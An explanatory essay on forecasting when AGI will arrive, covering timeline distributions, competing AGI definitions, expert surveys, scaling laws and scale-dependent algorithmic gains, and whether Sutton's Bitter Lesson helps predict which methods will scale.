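# Forecasting AGI When No One Can Tell in Advance Which Advances Will Scale

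## What AGI forecasts predict and where unforeseeable advances enter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. The leading AI companies say they are trying to build it, and researchers have tried for decades to predict when someone will succeed. They have polled experts, extended trends and compared computers with brains. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because people define AGI differently and partly because progress in AI is hard to foresee. Much of that progress comes from methods that keep improving with more computing power, and developers often learn which methods do so only by scaling them up. Forecasters today may therefore be unable to identify the method that will produce AGI, and some people conclude that its arrival can't be predicted.

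### Timelines

In AGI forecasting, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. It gives the probability of arrival by any given year, such as 2030, 2050 or 2100, and implies a probability that the milestone never arrives. Press reports often give only the median, the date by which the forecaster considers arrival as likely as not, and so omit much of the forecast.

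In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. They define this as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three made their forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Halstead's and Lifland's medians were only a year apart, at January 2029 and January 2030, but Halstead was 90% confident of arrival by January 2050 and Lifland only by October 2070. Kokotajlo, whose median was November 2027, was 90% confident of arrival by April 2030. The 90% dates matter far more than the medians to anyone deciding whether to start a thirty-year research programme.

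Lifland's timeline is also lopsided. His 10% date is less than three years before his median, while his 90% date is more than forty years after it. In a distribution of that shape, the most likely date comes well before the median, so it matters which of the two a forecaster is quoting. *AI 2027* depicted what its authors thought was most likely to happen, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but many readers took it for a median.

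Some forecasts also depend on conditions. Lifland and his colleagues assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median year of 2050 for AGI among the AI experts on its panel, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Without it, the chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, the experts' 75% date (0.8 × 0.75). The chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, seven or eight years after the reported median. This estimate is rough, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

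### Competing definitions of AGI

The panel's AGI must do much more than an automated coder. It must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that did all the programming at a technology company could still fail this test because it argued cases worse than a good trial lawyer.

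The median dates for the two milestones are some twenty years apart, though part of the gap comes from asking different people. Comparing forecasts within the panel avoids this problem. The same experts gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, twenty years before their date for AGI. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI, a gap of nineteen years.

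Wording can affect forecasts even when the milestones seem to be the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached 50% at 2047 for tasks and at 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at the same time or soon after. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. They suspect a framing effect, though the questions also differed in their preambles. A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. The forecast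 for the all-tasks milestone reached 50% at 17 years away when researchers named the year for a given probability, but at 34 years away when they named the probability for a given year.

Forecasters also disagree about when AI will reach the same milestone. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. In a forecasting exercise described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

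Other definitions fall between the coder and the panel's all-round professional, or beyond both. The AI Futures Project does not count its coder as AGI, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reserves the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, this would require, among other things, the ability to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely, though not all of them at once, since there might be too little computing power to run that many copies. Some forecasters give no threshold. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that a year later without a definition.

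### The machine-learning background

Nearly all the systems in these forecasts are *neural networks*, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During *training*, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, called the *loss*, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty in the right word gives zero.

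*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, needed to train or run a network. It rises with the size of the network and the amount of data the network processes.

A *large language model* is a big neural network trained to predict text across an enormous body of writing. Most use the *transformer*, an architecture (a plan of how the parts of a network connect) that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a transformer, the representation of each word can draw directly on those of other words in the passage. During training, the hardware can process all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, which made very large training runs practical. In *reinforcement learning*, a different way of training, the system tries something and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero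 learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

An *advance* here means a new architecture, training method or way of using a model that changes what a given amount of compute can achieve. Examples include the transformer and having a language model work through a problem at length before it answers. An advance *scales* if its benefit holds up or grows as compute rises by orders of magnitude. Researchers can express that benefit as the factor by which the advance cuts the compute needed for a given performance, and this factor may differ between small and very large models.

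### The argument from unforeseeable advances

With these terms the case against dating AGI runs as follows:

1. The date of AGI depends on when sufficient advances exist and developers have scaled them.
2. Often, people learn whether an advance scales only by scaling it.
3. The usual early sign of a promising advance, that the method seems general, is unreliable.
4. A forecast of AGI must therefore spread its probability widely over future dates.

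The claim that AGI depends on sufficient advances is hard to dispute because it leaves open whether those advances already exist. Cotra and Kokotajlo largely assume that they do or soon will. Their models estimate how much compute AGI requires and when developers will have that much, with new algorithms reducing the requirement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that important ideas about intelligence are probably still missing, though he does not hold this view strongly. He responds to Carl Shulman's argument that developers are now moving through possible levels of compute much faster than in most of AI's history, so the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing.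 He thinks deep insight is one of those inputs and is growing slowly, because insights build on one another and extra researchers can barely speed up the sequence. The dispute depends partly on whether today's systems have gaps that persist as they grow, and whether ordinary tinkering closes them.

Researchers can directly test the claim that people learn about scaling only by scaling. They can compare small training runs with large ones to see whether the same methods win at both sizes. They can also ask experts to rank ideas before anyone has tried them. If small runs were a perfect guide, the argument would fail, because a laboratory could try every candidate in small runs and know which to back. The argument therefore depends on how often small-run results fail to hold at larger sizes, which has to be measured.

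Many researchers treat a method's generality as a good sign, usually citing Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Benson-Tilsen accepts Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit computation have beaten hand-built expertise, but he adds that someone still has to find those methods. He is warier of the idea that AI "just needs" some general ingredient, such as memory or self-play. Self-play succeeded in AlphaZero, and in a broad sense it also drove the evolution of human intelligence, but it does not follow that AlphaZero's designers had most of what evolution had. Playing a board game against a copy of oneself is a limited form of self-play, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that most instances of a category lack its full power. His argument is a reason to doubt such inferences, but measuring how often they fail would require the histories of methods that looked general, both those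 that scaled and those that did not.

The last step is the least secure. Benson-Tilsen's forecast fits it well: 3% to 10% for AGI within the next ten to fifteen years, another 40% to 45% over the following forty-five or so, a median around 2075 and a long tail. Erdil's position in the 2023 dialogue had a similar structure. He gave even odds that a compute-based model captured all or most of what matters. If it did not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. But Kokotajlo, who has also thought hard about what could go wrong, puts most of his distribution for the Automated Coder within a span of three and a half years. His confidence rests on extending overall trends. A trend in performance may hold even though nobody can name the advances that will sustain it, just as an insurer can price policies without knowing which houses will burn down next year. Whether AI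 research is regular enough for this approach depends on how steady past trends have been and how well forecasts based on them have done. It also depends on the milestone, since a trend in coding may be weak evidence about the work of every other profession.

Even forecasters who extrapolate from trends make some allowance for what they cannot foresee. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project explains that he thought these figures were too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

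### Two readings of "no way to tell"

"There is no way to tell when AGI will come" can mean that nobody can be certain of the date or that nobody has any information about it. People easily confuse these two claims, and the four steps support only the first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, does not claim certainty. But it writes in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This is a rough timeline, and someone with no information could not write one. They would have to treat every future year alike, and spreading probability evenly over an endless series of years gives each year a probability of zero. Erdil similarly argues in *AI Timelines* that a forecaster who wants to be "more uncertain"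 still has to choose a typical timescale to be uncertain around. That choice needs a reason, such as how long comparable technologies have taken.

Not knowing when AGI will arrive does not show that it is far off. Ignorance of the date would be evidence of a distant arrival only if it were more likely when AGI is far off than when it is near, and people can be equally ignorant in both cases. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, a little over two months before the Wright brothers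 flew.

These examples all point in one direction, and someone could collect others that point the opposite way. When Grace and colleagues compared their surveys, the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had first dated in 2016 had moved later by the 2020s. Nor does ignorance show that AGI is near, and the book's website acknowledges that nobody knows that smarter-than-human AI is imminent. Erdil's preference for a long wait if scaling fails rests on more than ignorance. He bases it on the time it would make sense to expect for a technology that people believe possible but have no concrete plan to build. One can dispute whether AGI is such a technology, and the answer would depend on facts about AI research.

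## What it means for an advance to scale

Testing whether people can spot advances that scale first requires measuring how much an advance helps at different amounts of compute. Researchers use the term *compute-equivalent gain* for the factor by which an advance reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old training method takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one takes 10^20, the gain is 3.

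### From one number to a function

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to compare improvements that developers add after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. For a model trained with compute C, they noted its performance with the improvement, estimated the compute C' that would have produced the same performance without it, and divided C' by C to get the gain. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above 5. They gave each gain as a single number, estimated at whatever scale the improvement's inventors had used, and knew that this was a simplification. Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, usually helps a large model more than a small one. They left open how the gains would change with training compute.

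*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. A model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with compute C/f(C). If f(C) is 2 for every C, the new method halves the compute needed to train any model. The gain may instead grow with C, so that a method that cuts compute by a factor of 2 for a small model cuts it by a factor of 50 for a very large one. An advance does not scale if its gain shrinks as C grows, whether towards 1, where the new method saves no compute, or below 1, where it needs more compute than the old one.

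Sometimes the function has no value, because the old method stops improving before it matches the new one, no matter how much compute is used. An advance of that kind could matter more for AGI than any multiplier.

### Two curves that cross

A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. Some loss remains however good the model is, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The *reducible loss* is whatever lies above that floor. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reducible losses of two methods depend on compute as follows:

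- Method A: 10 × C^-0.05
- Method B: 15.1 × C^-0.06

B has the larger starting constant, but its loss falls faster. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers A's loss by about 11% and B's by about 13%.

At 10^16 FLOP, A's loss is 10 × 10^-0.8, or 1.585, and B's is 15.1 × 10^-0.96, or 1.656. B's loss is a little over 4% higher. The curves meet where 10 × C^-0.05 = 15.1 × C^-0.06. Dividing both sides by 10 × C^-0.06 gives C^0.01 = 1.51, so C = 1.51^100, or about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

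At 10^24 FLOP, B's loss is 15.1 × 10^-1.44, or 0.548. A reaches the same loss at compute C', where 10 × C'^-0.05 = 0.548. Then C'^0.05 = 18.24, so C' = 18.24^20, or about 1.66 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 17 times as much compute as B needs.

| Compute given to each method (FLOP) | A's loss | B's loss | Compute A needs to match B, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.585 | 1.656 | 0.42 |
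| 10^18 | 1.259 | 1.256 | 1.05 |
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 2.6 |
| 10^22 | 0.794 | 0.723 | 6.6 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | 0.548 | 17 |

A researcher who compared the methods only at 10^16 FLOP would reject B. At 10^24 FLOP, B's loss is only 13% lower, but the other method would need 17 times as much compute to match it. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) calculates a similar effect for real language models: where the exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in compute. Small errors in measuring loss therefore cause large errors in the estimated compute gain.

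The factor of 17 is calculated from B's budget of 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' notation starts from the old method's budget, so f(C) is C^(1/6)/961 and f(10^24) is about 10. Both figures are correct, and they would be equal if the gain were constant. When the gain grows with compute, readers need to know which method's compute the writer held fixed.

### Gains that shrink, reverse and grow

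Each pattern has real examples, though researchers do not always agree on which one they are seeing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers, the procedures that update a model's parameters during training. The best of the newer ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, the standard choice, in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient in models with 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues found a nearly steady 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They had derived a rule for adjusting the training settings to each model's size, and the advantage quickly disappeared when they used an unsuitable rule. The decline that Wen, Hall and colleagues found may therefore come from the training settings rather than the optimisers.

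Filtering training text is a clearer example of a reversal. Developers normally throw away most of the web text they collect and train on what looks best. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept about 2%. The raw text gave the worst loss of the six with little compute, but the best with enough compute.

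The models in this experiment trained on the same small collection many times, and the filtered versions began repeating sooner. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text might overtake a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, far more compute than any training run has used so far. Filtering can still help developers today, even if the benefit eventually disappears.

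The gain from the *mixture of experts*, a variant of the transformer, grows with compute. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many parameters while using a small share of them at a time. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over ordinary "dense" models rose steadily with compute. From their fitted law, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for one design.

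To check, they trained a model that had 17.5 billion parameters but used 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. This comparison confirms the size of the gain at one scale, while the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the many smaller runs.

### The sources of past gains

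Estimates of overall progress in AI methods have usually assumed a steady gain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law of the form

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data and E the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year, to represent better methods. On their estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months.

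That rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a little over fourteen halvings, or a total gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues were wary of this figure because they had seen no gain of even 10,000× in their data, and because the extrapolation did not account for the possibility that some methods help only at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where the 22,000× came from. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. In a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they replaced a modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. AdamW reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler optimiser. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple non-linear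 step inside each layer, by a factor of 1.17. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a suitable range.

The gains were smaller in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to make a "retro" transformer, the measured gap was 1.33×, not the 3.55× implied by the separate results. They suggest that modern components suit one another, so an old part does more damage in a new system than it did in its original one. If so, ablations exaggerate what each improvement contributed.

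They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and that reads text one token at a time. The gap was 7.9×. Published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues next trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Reducible loss fell in proportion to C^-0.093 for the transformer and C^-0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. On these curves, that ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The retro transformer, by contrast, had almost the same slope as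 the modern one, which suggests that the changes between them brought a roughly constant gain across scales.

The other growing gain came from correcting how developers divided their compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, where C is total compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, at around twenty tokens per parameter. This is called the *Chinchilla* rule, after the model the DeepMind team trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models used to derive it.

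The formulas show why the correction mattered more as budgets grew. At 10^19 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 23 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, so switching saves almost no compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives less than one token per parameter, and switching cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Ho and colleagues had separately calculated a similar range, from 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 to 4× for Google's much larger PaLM.

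Gundlach and colleagues extended all their curves to the 2023 compute budget and multiplied the gains. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule contributed 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else they counted 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, so that every doubling counts the same. The first two gains, which grow with compute, together come to about 1,300×, or 88% of the total on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same advances might yield a total of only about 20×.

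### How much depends on extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 6,000 times as many. The 352× figure is therefore a prediction about how LSTMs would perform far beyond the scale tested.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total changes when the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. It also changed when they revised the paper, as an earlier version gave 6,930×. Their conclusion that growing gains account for most of the progress is more robust, because it held in every variation they tried.

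Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, responds in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thinks the experiments give considerable support to scale dependence, but he objects to extrapolating them across five orders of magnitude because the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales. He also criticizes his own earlier work for assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

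The two studies disagree most about the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 6.6× for a budget of 10^22 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.2× to 28.2×. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to about the same budget is more than ten times the top of that interval. But Ho and colleagues' statistical model gave transformers and older networks the same slopes, so it was unlikely to detect a gain that grew with scale. They also tried models with varying slopes, which fitted the historical data almost as well. The historical data therefore can't establish whether the gain grows with scale, but training LSTMs at much larger scales could help answer the question.

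Another reply, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), suggests that Gundlach and colleagues have understated scale dependence. They count mixtures of experts as a constant 2× gain, whereas Tian and colleagues found a gain that grows with scale and exceeds 7×. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000× and the share due to growing gains from 88% to about 97%. The objection is weaker for the period in question, because Tian and colleagues' design dates from 2025 and the reconstruction stops in 2023. It does suggest that scale-dependent gains have continued since the transformer.

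A month later Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attributed much more of the progress to training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better data brought a 12× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain. They measured performance on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had used loss.

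The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, already a transformer, so they did not measure the switch to transformers, which is the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. They also acknowledge that their models were too small for gains that grow with scale to show up clearly. Their data gains may be specific to small models, since a small model has less capacity to waste on poor text, and Mohri and colleagues' reversal suggests the same. Still, scale dependence is unlikely to explain everything. Ho observes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

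### Why the baseline matters

When an advance's gain grows with compute, the apparent speed of progress depends on which method a researcher uses as the baseline. Suppose a laboratory uses method B from the invented example for four years without changing it, while its compute budget rises tenfold each year from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. A researcher who compares its models with method A would find gains of 2.6×, 4.2×, 6.6×, 10× and 17×, an improvement of 58% a year, while one who compares them with method B would find no improvement in method.

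Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their reconstruction. If developers keep training transformers with mixtures of experts on ever larger budgets, the measured gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The gain over dense transformers stays at 2×, assuming mixtures of experts provide a constant gain. A claim that AI methods improve threefold a year therefore means little without a baseline and an amount of compute. The same rate could come from a stream of new ideas or from rising spending on one old idea, and a forecaster who expects spending to slow needs to know which.

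### Why an important advance can look modest

A single small experiment measures how well a method performs with one amount of compute, but the method's value at large scale depends mostly on how quickly its performance improves as compute grows. If Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves held at small scales, the transformer and the LSTM would perform equally well at around 10^13 FLOP, and a researcher working with budgets of that size would see no reason to switch. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

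Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better, as method B does. Laboratories may have already tried and discarded some of them. Running each candidate at several sizes would begin to show how its effect changes with scale. Method B's disadvantage, for instance, falls from 9% at 10^14 FLOP to a little over 4% at 10^16. But trends fitted to small models can also mislead, as the history of Kaplan's rule shows.

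Larger budgets make such advances easier to notice. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. At the scale of 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat the LSTM by so much that its inventor could hardly overlook it. At small scale, the same flaws might have hidden the advantage. Laboratories that keep increasing their compute may therefore need less insight to recognise a good idea.

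## The case for treating generality as a sign that a method will scale

Small experiments can fail to show how much an advance will help at scale, so researchers look for other clues before they commit a large budget, and generality is one of the most popular. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that people at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from extra compute without further work. They treat the answer as a proxy for whether the idea is worth pursuing.

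Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of compute, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as though their compute will stay constant, which would make adding their own knowledge of the problem one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available soon after a typical project ends. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton puts the rate at a doubling every 18 months, which is a factor of 4 over a three-year project and about 100 over ten years.

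Sutton claims that built-in human knowledge always helps at first, but that progress later levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way. Researchers who spend time encoding expertise have less time to work on using more compute, and they grow attached to their approach. The added rules also complicate the system, which makes it harder to apply general methods later. Sutton thinks knowledge and computation can coexist in principle, but that one strongly tends to displace the other.

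Two kinds of technique seem to him to keep improving with more compute, however much they already have. *Search* means examining many possible actions before choosing one, as a chess program does with sequences of moves. *Learning* means adjusting a system in response to data or experience. Whatever the subject, more compute lets a search look further ahead and lets a learning system use a bigger network and more examples.

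### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by deep search on special hardware. This dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also used a lot of human chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. Its designers considered one of these features, the value of a rook behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn, critical to the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses that a program that learned chess from the rules alone would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, although DeepMind's AlphaZero later mastered the game that way.

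Progress in computer Go followed a similar path about twenty years after chess. Programmers had long tried to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game, and Sutton writes that this work proved irrelevant or worse once others combined large-scale search with self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games. AlphaZero learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo. This is probably the cleanest comparison available, though the two programs also differed in architecture.

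The American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants wrote programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer the words behind a series of sounds from probabilities estimated on recordings. The statistical programs did much more computation and won. Deep learning later moved the field further towards statistical methods and more computation.

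Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks later replaced those programs. According to Sutton, these networks use only *convolution*, in which the same small filter passes over the whole image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image do not matter. Those are still human ideas about images, so "general" here means more general than the alternatives.

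Drew Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) uses a case from chess as evidence against Sutton. A program called Leela learned chess from the rules by playing an enormous number of games and became the best in the world. The team behind Stockfish, a conventional program, then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, put it inside their finely engineered search, and overtook Leela. This refutes the idea that the most general system always wins. But the small network replaced rules that people had written for judging positions, so Stockfish improved by replacing human knowledge with learning.

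### Why generality might predict scaling

These cases have a plausible explanation. An assumption built into a system rules out some possible solutions. If the assumption is roughly right, the system needs less data and compute to find a good one. If it is wrong, the system keeps making the same errors no matter how much compute it gets. A method with fewer assumptions therefore performs worse at first but has fewer limits on how much it can improve with scale.

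Consider a hypothetical example in which compute doubles every 18 months and c is the available compute as a multiple of today's budget. A hand-built system has an error rate of 10% + 10% × c^-0.5, and a general method has one of 40% × c^-0.25. Today the hand-built system's error rate is 20% and the general method's is 40%. After a three-year project, compute has grown fourfold and the rates are 15% and 28%, so the researchers reasonably conclude that the hand-built system is better. The general method overtakes it only after a little over eleven years, when c is about 194 and both error rates are about 10.7%. When c reaches 10,000, the general method's error rate is 4%, while the hand-built system's is still just over 10%.

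General methods can also draw on more data. A program based on a theory of the vocal tract can learn only from speech, whereas a network that predicts text can learn from nearly anything people have written. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's GPT-2 generalised well, where GPT-1 had not, because it learned from pages across the internet rather than from a narrow body of fiction (*Dario Amodei*).

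The data-filtering experiment by Mohri and colleagues fits the same pattern, because filters based on people's judgement of good text helped only when compute was scarce.

The mechanism works only if the built-in assumptions are wrong or incomplete. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physical laws. A symmetry that holds exactly imposes no ceiling. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that Sutton's lesson applies mostly where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express in mathematics. That describes language and everyday reasoning fairly well, so the lesson may apply well to AGI.

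The lack of a ceiling also doesn't show how fast a method will improve. A program that tried random code until something worked would be as general as a method can be, but so slow that it would be useless. If the general method in the example had an exponent of 0.02 instead of 0.25, it would need about 10^30 times today's compute to reduce its error rate to 10%. Generality is at best evidence about how good a method can eventually get, and developers also need to know how quickly it improves with more compute.

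### Three claims that share a name

People have drawn claims of very different strength from Sutton's essay. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. She doubts that many of her colleagues in language processing seriously hold the hard reading, because large models still have serious faults that nobody knows how to fix.

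Amodei comes close to this view. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he regards Sutton's argument as basically the same. He told Patel that clever techniques don't matter very much, and that what matters is the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of measures that keep the calculations numerically stable. This list includes more than scale. Someone had to invent the objectives and the stabilising measures, and some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from such stabilising measures.

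Algorithms still matter, though some people conclude otherwise, because someone must find the general methods. Benson-Tilsen makes this point in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He says that aiming computing power at a task is a different problem from encoding what experts know about it, but that researchers may be as short of ideas for it as ever. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that the field needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation.

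The switch from LSTMs to transformers supports this. Both learn from raw text with almost no built-in linguistics, so a researcher who followed the soft reading in 2017 would have approved of both. Yet by Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, that switch contributed more than any other change to progress in the following years. A laboratory could have used Sutton's lesson to rule out hand-written grammars, but the lesson gave it no reason to replace LSTMs with transformers.

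### Applying the rule beforehand

To use the soft reading, a forecaster needs a date by which the general method will perform better. Sutton says "ultimately", and Nielsen objects that this could mean five years or a hundred. In the invented example, anyone who switched to the general method at the start would have spent more than eleven years with the worse system.

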